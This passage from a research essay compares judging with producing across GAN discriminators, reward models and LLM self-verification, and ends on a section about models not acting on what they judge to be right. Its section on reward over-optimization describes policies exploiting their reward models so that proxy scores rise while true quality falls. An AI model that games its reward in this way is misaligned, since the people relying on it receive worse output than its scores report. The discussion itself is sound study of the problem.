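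Goodfellow and colleagues saw that early in training, generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The generator learns from how the objective responds to small changes in its images. With the original objective, this response is proportional to D, the probability the discriminator gives an image of being real. If D is 0.1%, the training signal is a thousandth of its full strength, just when the generator has most to learn. The researchers therefore trained the generator to minimize −log D instead, which makes the signal proportional to 1 − D, or 0.999 in this case.

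Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that the problem persists beyond early training. They trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. This happened even with the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked remarkably good.

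Their explanation is geometric. Suppose a generator turns 100 random numbers into an image of 12,000 numbers. Its images can vary in at most 100 independent ways, so they form a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. Real images seem to form a thin sheet too, since most arrangements of pixels look like static. Two such sheets almost never coincide over a sizable area, just as two curves drawn at random on paper usually cross only at separate points. Some discriminator can therefore tell the two sets apart perfectly, however good the generated images look.

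Judging was clearly easier than producing here, since a new discriminator needed only a few dozen steps to beat a generator that had trained for much longer. But the discriminator only had to find some difference between the real and generated pictures, possibly one that no person could see, so its perfect accuracy does not show that it had learned what makes a picture look like a dog.

A perfect discriminator is also useless for training. It scores every generated image 0, even slightly better ones, so its scores can't show how the generator should change. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that when a discriminator is within ε of a perfect one, the generator's training signal under the original objective is smaller than Mε / (1 − ε), where M reflects how strongly the generator's images respond to changes in its parameters. At ε = 0.01, the limit is about 1% of M. In their experiment, the signal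 shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator steps. The −log D version avoided this, but its signal became large and erratic, and the resulting updates made the images noticeably worse.

They suggested adding random noise to both real and generated images, which thickens the two sheets until they overlap. They also suggested using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the generated examples would have to move to match the real ones. Suppose every real example is the number 0 and the generator always outputs 3. Changing its output to 1 would be an improvement, but a perfect discriminator would still reject it with certainty. The Wasserstein distance, however, would fall from 3 to 1. This distance became the basis of the Wasserstein GAN later that year. Other methods changed how many steps each network takes or restricted the discriminator. *Stabilizing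 Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reported that changing the generator's loss had reduced the problem of the vanishing signal but not fully solved it.

### Knowledge left in the discriminator

If a discriminator can still distinguish generated images from real ones at the end of training, it may contain information that the generator lacks. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* by using the discriminator to select which of the generator's images to keep.

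The method follows from the formula for D*. Rearranging it shows how much more common an image is among real images than among generated ones:

p_data(x) / p_g(x) = D*(x) / (1 − D*(x))

In the earlier example, this ratio is 5 for dogs and about 0.56 for cats. The method keeps each picture with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest ratio, so it keeps every dog and about 11% of the cats. Out of 1,000 generated pictures, that leaves 100 dogs and 100 of the 900 cats, which is the right balance. The method uses only the judge to make this correction and leaves the generator unchanged, but it discards 800 pictures.

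Real discriminators only approximate D*, so Azadi and colleagues had to adapt the method. In one set of images, 98.9% would have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being accepted, so they raised the acceptance rates. They then tried the method on points arranged in 25 clusters. The share of generated points that fell close to a cluster rose from 70% to 90%, and the points still covered nearly all 25, so the filter had not just favored a few easy clusters.

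They also tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The Inception Score, which is higher when another network can confidently classify the images and they cover many classes, rose from 62.4 to 76.1. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of real and generated images, improved from 14.8 to just under 14. The filter therefore made images much more recognizable but brought their overall statistics only slightly closer to those of real photographs.

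A filter with no useful information would not have improved either score, so the discriminator had information that the generator did not use. Azadi and colleagues suggested that modeling a distribution may be harder than noticing that a model of it is imperfect. They also suggested that the generators may not have trained long enough. In the ImageNet test, they added a layer to the discriminator and trained it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, so some of the information may have come from this extra training.

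Diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, have since replaced GANs for most image generation. Researchers still use discriminators as filters in other kinds of model, as in *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026).

### Do reward models generalize better than policies?

A reward model judges something closer to quality than a discriminator does, because it learns from people's preferences. Dong and colleagues conjectured that the reward model generalizes better than the policy, but they did not test this directly. They measured their judges by how often the judges picked the better of two replies, and their policies by win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate was 22.5% after training on a fixed set of comparisons and 31.3% after three rounds in which the reward model ranked new replies. The increase shows that the judge's rankings of new replies were useful.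 But the two tests have no common scale, so they cannot show whether the judge or the policy generalized better.

Other researchers have put both on one scale by using the policy itself as a judge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method, known as DPO, also turns the policy into an implicit reward model of the kind described earlier, with the score

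r(reply) = β log [π(reply) / π₀(reply)]

where π and π₀ are the reply's probabilities now and before training, and β is a constant. The paper left open how well such policies would generalize to unfamiliar material compared with policies trained using an explicit reward model.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that implicit reward models fit their training data but were less accurate than explicit ones on new comparisons, especially those that differed from the training data. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported a similar result for a policy trained with a separate judge. The judge picked the better of two replies more often than the policy did, counting the policy's pick as the reply to which it gave the higher average probability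 per word. This comparison favors the judge, because the policy's training did not require its probabilities to rank replies correctly.

Razin and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of judge, described earlier, gave more mixed results. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge preferred the better reply, averaged over six language models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
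|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat replies | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same replies, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | New math answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math answers from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment on rewording. They trained explicit and implicit judges to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed, and both kinds were perfect on the training replies. When the researchers reworded the replies, the explicit judges were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

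This happens because the two judges compute their scores differently. An explicit judge uses internal representations that are similar for replies with similar meanings, so raising the score of "I agree" also raises the score of "Yes, that's right". An implicit judge adds up the log probabilities of individual words. Making one word more likely at some point in a reply makes its alternatives less likely, so training on "I agree" can lower the score of a paraphrase.

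The last row of the table is evidence against the idea that judges are robust. After training on math, the explicit judge was nearly perfect on math but no better than chance on chat and code. A chatbot given further training on math could probably still hold a conversation. If so, the producer would be more robust than the judge in this case, though Razin and colleagues did not test that.

All these experiments compare one judge with another, and a policy's ability to rank replies may be weak evidence of how well it writes in unfamiliar situations.

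Swamy and colleagues came closer to comparing a judge with a producer. They trained policies to write summaries of Reddit posts and reward models to judge them, using the same human comparisons of summaries and the same starting network. They first trained a policy directly on the comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 new summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers trained the policy further on the best and worst. The policy improved without any new human judgments. As with Azadi and colleagues' discriminator, the judge had learned something from the data that the producer had not.

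But the judge's advantage did not seem to come from handling unfamiliar material especially well. Swamy and colleagues tested three kinds of judge on new comparisons similar to the training data, and then used each to pick the best of several summaries written by a policy. The judges ranked in exactly the same order on both tasks. The reward model was already better on the familiar comparisons, and it was also better at picking summaries. Swamy and colleagues also doubted that either policies or reward models generalize very well to unfamiliar material.

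Swamy and colleagues disagree with Razin and colleagues about why explicit reward models judge better than implicit ones. Swamy and colleagues think an implicit judge has to learn something more complex, because its scores also define a policy. Razin and colleagues object that an implicit judge can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to write them, as in their graph experiment. They attribute its lower accuracy to its reliance on particular words. Their experiment with reworded replies supports this, because in that experiment agreement was no harder to write than to recognize. The complexity of the task could still explain why policies improve when they learn from a reward model.

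*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) also reports a benefit from a separate reward model when chatbots are trained on a continuing supply of new comparisons. The best attempts without a reward model did better than training on a fixed set of comparisons, but not as well as the method that used a reward model. There is now fairly strong evidence that a separate judge helps to train a policy, but still only weak evidence that the judge's performance falls less than the policy's in new situations, because none of these studies measured how much either one fell.

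### How small is a reward model?

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Millidge took the small size of reward models as a sign that judging is easy. The layer that developers add to a language model to make a reward model is certainly small. Dong and colleagues built their reward model on Llama 3 8B, which represents a text internally as 4,096 numbers at each position, and the added layer needs only one weight for each number.

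But those 4,096 numbers are useful only because the rest of the network has already learned from an enormous amount of text by predicting the next word, which is also how it writes. A small layer can then turn what it learned into a judgment. This supports the claim that a network that can already produce text needs little extra to judge. If anything, developers train these networks to produce first and judge second, so this does not show that judging comes first.

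Dong and colleagues compared a version of the model that they simply asked to choose between two replies with one they had trained as a reward model. Their results show how much of the judging ability the model had before that training.

| Type of comparison | Asked to choose, no extra training | Trained as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| Difficult chat | 44.3% | 65.1% |
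| Safety | 71.3% | 87.8% |
| Reasoning | 73.5% | 86.4% |

The model was already a good judge of ordinary chat, but it did worse than guessing on difficult comparisons, and even the trained version was right only about two-thirds of the time. Training also took real effort, contrary to Millidge's impression that reward models never receive much. Dong and colleagues assembled all the public comparison data they could find and credited much of their judge's success to extra examples about safety and reasoning.

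The layer's dependence on the original network also affects what the judge prefers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared reward models built on different language models. Even with identical preference data and training, the reward models differed in how much they favored words about agency, such as achievement, over words about communion, such as closeness to others. The researchers traced this difference to the probabilities the original language models gave to words, and it persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data. A reward model's standards therefore come partly from the network that learned to produce text, not only from the people whose preferences it is supposed to predict.

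A better test of Millidge's point is to make the whole judge smaller. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of different sizes to choose the best of several summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one gave no clear improvement. So a good judge of these summaries can be smaller than the model that produces them. But this may be because people's preferences between short summaries are simple or inconsistent, which would leave a larger judge with little more to learn. It would be risky to assume the same about judging a mathematical proof.

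### What happens when a policy optimizes against its judge

Reward models are usually tested for accuracy on ordinary replies, but in training they have to score replies from a policy that keeps changing to earn higher scores. Dong and colleagues point to an Anthropic training run in which replies became, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as probable as before. After a change that large, the reward model is scoring replies that its training data almost never contained.

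Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when policies are optimized against a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge every reply would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained other reward models, the "proxies", on the gold model's choices between replies, and then optimized policies against the proxies. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

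The gold score follows a regular curve. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, it is

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original one, so it measures how far training has moved the policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and on how much data it learned from. The curve starts at zero and peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. By the time d reaches 7.4, the whole gain has disappeared, and further training makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

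An example shows how an accurate judge can produce such a curve. Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's replies is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the judge scores almost all of them perfectly. But one reply in 1,000 is confident nonsense with a true quality of 0, and the judge gives it 11. Given two random replies, the judge picks the better one about 99.8% of the time. The chatbot writes n replies to each question and returns the one the judge scores highest.

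| Replies written (n) | Average score from the judge | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 11.0 | 0.1 |

The judge is very helpful when choosing among 10 replies, but among 5,000 at least one is almost certain to be nonsense, and the judge selects it. The judge is still as accurate on ordinary replies, but picking the highest-scoring reply turns up the rare ones it gets wrong. Reinforcement learning has the same effect because it makes high-scoring replies more common. This matters more for the claim about robustness than an ordinary change of subject does, because a judge that guides a producer's training always scores outputs selected in this way.

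Millidge conceded that policies can exploit reward models and pointed to two factors, a lack of restraint on the policy and a large gap in power between the policy and the judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's results suggest that neither factor matters quite as expected. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but they over-optimized by about the same amount as smaller ones and reached their best gold score at about the same distance from the original policy. Penalizing policies for moving away from the original raised the proxy score at a given distance without measurably improving the gold score, though such a penalty can still keep a policy from moving too far.

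Policies trained without a separate reward model also get worse when training pushes them too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, which train the policy directly on comparisons. It used GPT-4's choices between replies as the measure of true quality and found that the same curve fitted these methods well. Adjusting for the tendency to write longer replies did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Over-optimization is therefore not evidence that judges are less robust than producers.

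More human comparisons should make the judge more accurate, which would allow the policy to move further before its quality declines. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far developers should let a policy move for a given number of comparisons.

Developers can also keep updating the judge with comparisons of the policy's latest replies, so that it learns about new errors as they become common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes several studies in which this improved results, but notes that a reward model trained alongside one policy may not work for a completely new one. Like a discriminator, such a judge learns to catch the mistakes of the producer it trained with. Updating is not always enough even for that producer. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* reports that earlier methods of this kind collapsed after enough rounds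 of training, and that preventing this required changing how the policy learned from the judge's scores.

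## Language models that judge their own answers

A language model can write an answer and then judge whether it is right, so researchers can compare the two abilities in one network. Reward models did not allow such a close comparison, because developers had trained the judge and the policy differently. To measure self-judgment, researchers often have a model discard the answers it judges wrong, then check whether the remaining ones are better.

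Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call the improvement the generation-verification gap. For a generator f and a verifier g, it is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J(f) is the average quality of the generator's answers, such as the share that are correct. The verifier gives each answer a score û_g, and w turns the score into a weight, for example 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. With those weights, the first term is the average quality of the accepted answers. When f and g are the same model, the gap is how much the model raises the average quality of its answers by judging them itself.

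### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 math problems and gets 30 right. It then judges its own answers, accepting 80% of the right ones (24) and 30% of the wrong ones (21). Of the 45 accepted answers, 24 are right, or 53%. The gap between this and the original 30% is 23 percentage points.

If the model instead accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, it would keep 15 right answers and 35 wrong ones. As before, 30% would be right, so the gap would be zero. The gap is positive whenever a model accepts a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. A positive gap therefore shows that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not that it judges answers better than it produces them.

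The judge's accuracy can also mislead. The judge in the example classifies 73 of the 100 answers correctly, but a judge that rejected every answer would classify 70 correctly and be useless as a filter.

The size of the gap also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. In every row of the table, the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The last column gives the relative gap, which is the gap divided by the largest possible improvement.

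| Right before filtering | Right after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 7 points | 8% |
| 30% | 53% | 23 points | 33% |
| 60% | 80% | 20 points | 50% |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points | 60% |

With this judge, the gap peaks at 24 points when the model is right 38% of the time. It shrinks when the model is rarely right, because there are few correct answers to keep, or nearly always right, because there are few wrong ones to remove. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found a similar pattern when GPT-4o judged answers from models of different strengths. The gains were largest for weak-to-medium models.

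### Self-judgment in larger models

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have been trained to predict text but not further trained as chatbots. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. On two math benchmarks, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining. This held in several model families when the model explained its reasoning before scoring an answer, but less reliably when it only labeled the answer correct or incorrect. The absolute gap showed no similar trend.

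The rise in the relative gap does not by itself show that larger models are better judges. In the table above, the judge stays the same, and the relative gap grows from 8% to 60% only because the model produces more right answers.

Song and colleagues provide better evidence by having different models score the same answers. When the smallest Qwen-2 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored its own answers to grade-school math problems, filtering by those scores raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. When the 72-billion-parameter model scored the same answers, accuracy rose by 21.6 points, so the larger model was clearly the better judge. But it gained only 2.3 points from scoring its own answers, and filtering them by the smallest model's scores lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and they are harder to detect.

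The benefit also depends on the task. The next table shows how often Qwen-2 models were right before filtering and how many points they gained by judging their own answers. The Sudoku puzzles had only four rows and four columns.

| Model size | Trivia, right | Trivia, gap | Sudoku, right | Sudoku, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
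| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Judging their own answers hardly helped models with trivia. Song and colleagues suggest that a model must know a fact both to answer a question about it and to check the answer.

Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, since a checker only has to make sure that no number repeats in a row, column or block. Yet only the largest model benefited from judging its own answers, and its accuracy nearly tripled. A task that is easy to check in theory may still be too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' training text contained plenty of math checking but little Sudoku checking.

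These results fit poorly with the idea that judging comes first. Song and colleagues report that the smallest models in several families solved some math problems but gained nothing from most methods of judging their answers. Useful self-judgment seems to grow with capability. But the smallest Qwen-2 model did gain 3.4 points when the researchers ranked its answers by the probability it gave to the word "correct".

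Small and large models are also separate networks, not stages in one network's development. A small model may detect a wrong answer but fail to follow the instructions for scoring it, much as two-year-olds may notice a strange sentence without understanding the "good or silly" game.

### Training on the answers that pass

If a model's accepted answers are better than its average answer, developers can train it on the accepted ones. The model should then produce such answers more often, and its ability to produce good answers should catch up with its ability to judge them. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of this training, in both small and large models.

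Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, proposed a formula for the decline. They compared a "solver", which writes one answer, with a "verifier", which writes several and selects one. They assumed that the verifier starts ahead, that the gap between the two drives both to improve, and that the solver improves faster. These assumptions give

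G(t) = G_∞ + (G₀ − G_∞) e^(−k(α−β)t)

where G₀ is the gap at the start, G_∞ is where it settles, and t is the number of passes through the training questions. α and β set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, and k is a constant. For example, if the gap starts at 10, settles at 2 and loses half of the remaining difference every two passes, it will be 6 after two passes, 4 after four and 3 after six.

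Curves of this shape fitted the measured gaps closely. In one experiment, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, went from solving 30% of a set of competition math problems to solving 44% after ten passes, without any outside answers. But Sun and colleagues assumed that the verifier starts ahead, so the formula cannot explain how the verifier got ahead.

Their measure also favors the verifier. They measured capability mainly by the probability the model assigned to its own answers. From 16 answers, the verifier discarded those the model had scored too low and chose the most probable of the rest, so it would look more capable even if the scores were random. The verifier's answers were more often correct in nearly all the models, which is more meaningful, but picking a probable answer from 16 can improve accuracy without any real checking.

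Both groups found that this kind of training made a model more likely to be right on a single attempt, but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to recognize rare correct answers, so it discards them and settles on a common mistake. In their experiments, part of the first round's improvement was also superficial, because it came from models learning to put the answer in the required format.

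### When production is ahead

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argued that language models reverse the usual human order. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarizing an article. In one version of each task, the model or person wrote a response, and human raters decided whether it was acceptable. In the other version, the model or person picked the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one of the models beat people at writing but did worse than people at picking.

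West and colleagues also asked models questions about text the models had written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house. When asked about the story, it answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

These comparisons show that the models were worse at judging than people who write equally well would be, but not that the models judged worse than they wrote. For images, the models picked the right picture more accurately than they generated one, though less accurately than people did. The image tests also used different networks for picking and generating.

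How hard it is to pick the right answer depends heavily on the wrong options. GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the others were about unrelated topics, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors. People did about equally well in both cases. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* suggests that such deliberately difficult options may explain why the models seemed better at producing answers than at picking them. That would not explain the whole result, because West and colleagues wrote subtly wrong options for only two of the language tasks. The drop to 19% is also evidence that the model's judgment was more fragile than people's.

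Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, made a fairer comparison by having models choose among their own answers. A model wrote several answers to a question, and the researchers compared the one it judged best with one taken at random. Both came from the same set of answers and were marked the same way, so the choice of wrong options could not favor judging or producing. The tests covered math, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, with models ranging from LLaMA-2 to GPT-4-turbo.

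In 54 of 56 comparisons, the answer the model chose was not significantly better than one picked at random. Some models did much worse when they chose. LLaMA-2 7B, for example, fell from 37% to 20% on trivia. The strongest models usually gained slightly, as GPT-4-turbo did on grade-school math, rising from 93.6% to 94.3%. Jiang et al. note that Saunders et al. and Kadavath et al. had already reported in 2022 that weaker models are poor at discriminating.

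GPT-4-turbo had little room to improve, since a perfect judge could have added at most 6.4 points. Choosing among a model's answers to a question also cannot help when all of them are right or all are wrong. The weaker models had plenty of room to improve, but choosing among their own answers did not raise their scores.

Jiang and colleagues then made the wrong answers in the trivia test easier to spot by replacing them with correct answers to other questions. The models chose the correct answer far more often than they had produced it. A model that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia may well prefer Sydney to Canberra when it judges, but it can easily reject "Mozart". Tests with unrelated wrong answers therefore make a model seem better at checking its own work than it is.

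Comparing multiple-choice with open questions can thus favor either judging or producing. A short list of options makes guessing easier, as in the signal-detection example, but judging becomes harder when the options include the wrong answers the model itself is most likely to give.

### Reasoning models and shared errors

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. These included reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. They measured the same quantity as in the worked example: the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right.

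The reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, while older models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained more. Comparing Qwen models before and after this further training gave a similar result. The training made them better at solving problems but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. They also became better at judging answers from other model families.

Shared errors can explain this. A model that has learned that 7 × 8 is 54 will make that mistake when it solves a problem and miss it when it checks the answer. Suppose that half of the wrong answers in the worked example come from mistakes of this kind, and that the model accepts them as often as right answers, 80% of the time. If it still accepts 30% of the other wrong answers, it accepts 24 right answers and about 38 wrong ones in total. Only 38% of the accepted answers are then right, and the gap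 falls from 23 points to 8. Lu and colleagues found that the more a judge's own solutions resembled those of the model it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted.

They also proposed that reasoning models have little left to gain because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, a small gap could mean that the model judges well and has already used that judgment while solving. But such phrases do not prove that the model is checking. Other research, which Chen's group cites in a study described below, found that much of this apparent checking has little effect on the final answer.

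*Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) also suggests that models do not always use their ability to judge while solving a problem. The study added contradictions to tax cases, such as a couple who file jointly in one sentence and separately in another. Four models that reason step by step had solved about 90% or more of the original cases. When asked for the tax due in the altered cases, they declined to answer at most 15% of the time, although their instructions allowed them to decline. When asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent, the same models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. They were judging the question rather than their own answers, so shared errors mattered less.

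How well a model judges its answers also depends on the method it uses. In *V1* (2026), a reasoning model solved competition math problems by writing many solutions and combining them. It reached high accuracy sooner when it compared its solutions in pairs, but scoring them one at a time made it slower than not checking them. A weak result from one method therefore does not show that a model cannot judge.

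### Teaching a model to check

A model that checks answers badly can learn to check them better. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) used Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. One copy of the model wrote a solution, a second copy criticized it, and the first revised it, for up to 20 rounds. Without special training, the critic kept giving higher scores even after the solutions stopped improving.

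The researchers then gave one copy of the critic a correct solution to compare with the model's attempt, which made errors much easier to find. They trained another copy to give the same criticism without seeing the correct solution. On difficult science questions that the model had never solved in the initial trials, accuracy was 1.5% without a critic, 2.1% with the untrained critic and 21.0% with the trained one.

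The model could therefore learn to judge much better than it did by default. But the improvement depended on having correct solutions during training, so it does not show that the model had good judgment from the start. Comparing an attempt with a correct solution is also a different task from judging the attempt without one. For example, a student with an answer key can mark homework without knowing how to solve the problems.

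Even checking a solution's final answer against an answer key can miss mistakes in its reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution that reaches the correct answer, 45, despite stating that 9 × 5 is 50. This check would accept the solution, but a program that recalculated each step caught the error. However, results from such a program measure its own ability to judge, not the model's.

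Wu and Raghunathan also trained the solver while it received the trained critic's feedback. On hard math problems, its first attempts, made before any criticism, improved from 36.7% to 47.7% correct. The same amount of further ordinary training did not improve them. In a separate comparison, most of the improvement in first attempts remained when the solver criticized its own answers without being trained to do so, although training still rewarded it for matching known answers. Practice in responding to judgments can evidently make a model better at producing answers.

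In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some copies of Qwen2.5 models only to solve math problems and others only to judge whether their own solutions were right. The table shows how accurately each copy then judged another model's solutions.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
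| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues concluded that learning to solve does not improve checking. This fits the results for the two smaller models, but the largest model improved at checking almost as much from practice in solving as from practice in checking.

More surprisingly, they found that learning to check improved solving. Averaged over six math benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 38.4% of problems after training only to check, and 38.9% after training only to solve. After training to check, its solutions were also about a quarter as long. One likely reason for the improvement is that a model often has to work out the answer before it can check someone else's, so training in checking includes practice in solving. This overlap makes it hard to tell which ability develops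 first.

### Which ability appears first in training

Testing saved copies of a network from different points in its training is the closest machine counterpart to testing children at different ages. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* tested ten such copies of OLMo 7B, an open language model, on number puzzles. Early in pretraining, the model improved faster at favoring the correct answer in a list than at writing it.

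Both results came from the same set of probabilities, so the difference may not show that judging comes before producing. A model will choose a correct answer with a probability of 2% over listed alternatives at 1% each, but it will rarely write that answer without the list. The researchers interpreted the difference as an effect of task demands, and it was smaller in larger models. Song and colleagues' relative gap was larger in larger models, but this does not conflict with the earlier finding, because their gap is a measure of how well a model filters its own answers, not of how much a list of answers helps it.

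Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked the two abilities with separate questions. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. Because the facts were invented, no model could have learned them earlier. The training text contained only statements of each fact, worded in different ways. After every pass through this text, the researchers asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the correct cure and to reject a wrong one.

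All eight models learned to verify answers before they learned to generate them. For a period, a model could confirm the right cure and reject the wrong one, but could almost never name the right one. The gap usually closed with more training, although it never fully closed in one of the smallest models. This is the clearest evidence so far that a network learns to judge before it learns to produce, because both tests used the same facts, network and training.

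Song and colleagues found almost no gap for trivia because their models judged only their own answers. A model that never writes the right answer cannot benefit from recognizing it. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer, so their test could detect whether a model recognized it.

The order may still come from the difference between the tests. Guessing helps much more with verifying an answer than with producing one, so a single, gradually strengthening memory would be enough to pass the verification test first, as in the signal-detection example.

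In Davidson and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When verifying scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for an average of 84%. A model that knew half the scores perfectly and nothing about the rest would average 75% when verifying, because it would guess right on half of the games it did not know. Guessing could therefore account for 25 of the 34 points between 50% and 84%. The other nine suggest that GPT 5.4 had partial knowledge that helped it judge scores but was not enough to produce them, as might happen if it remembered only which team won.

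The researchers then trained their eight models on unrelated facts. The models soon lost most of their ability to produce the invented facts, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and by less. This result directly supports Millidge's claim about robustness, because both abilities went through the same change. But it has the same weakness as the evidence about order, because a model with a fading memory would also fail the harder test first. The experiment also covered only one kind of change, forgetting, and the models did not have to judge anything new.

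Judging was less reliable when the researchers changed the answers in the training statements, for example by giving a disease a different cure. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. For some facts this is reasonable, since a disease can have two cures and no statement had said that the old one was false. But the strongest models made a similar mistake about weekly music charts, where only one song can hold each position. They were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the position a week earlier or later.

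Davidson and colleagues added their facts to pretrained models. These models could already interpret questions and apply the concept of a false statement, so they had to learn only the new facts. It is still unknown whether verification also comes first when a network learns language and reasoning from scratch.

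## Whether models act on what they judge to be right

Davidson and colleagues' models could recognize a correct answer before they could give it. In other cases, a model identifies the right action and is able to take it, but does something else. This knowing-doing gap matters for alignment because good judgment is little protection if the model doesn't act on it.

### Working out the best move and not making it

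*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) looked for this gap in Gemma2 27B, an open language model from Google. The test involves choosing repeatedly among several options, like buttons that pay out at different unknown rates. An agent has to balance pressing the button that has paid best against trying others that might pay more. A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, gives each button a value. In a common version, this is

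UCB = average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the agent learns more about a button, and it is infinite for a button the agent has never tried. The agent always presses the button with the highest value.

Suppose an agent has pressed button A ten times for an average payout of 0.6, button B five times for an average of 0.5, and button C never. The values are 1.34 for A, 1.54 for B and infinity for C, so the agent should press C. The researchers would classify C as optimal, B as greedy because it has the highest value among the buttons already tried, and A as "other".

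The researchers tested whether Gemma knew the UCB method by having it write out the method and compute the values, which they compared with the true ones. To test whether it acted on that knowledge, they told it to use its own figures and recorded which kind of choice it made. Gemma showed the gap that Paglieri et al. and Ruoss et al. had observed in 2024, in which a model has the knowledge a task requires but does not use it when it acts.

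Gemma had nothing to gain by choosing the wrong button, so in that respect it resembles the three-year-olds who pointed to the right tray and then sorted by the old rule more than the children who kept their stickers. But "knowing" here means doing arithmetic correctly, and a model can apply a formula without understanding why an untried button is worth pressing.

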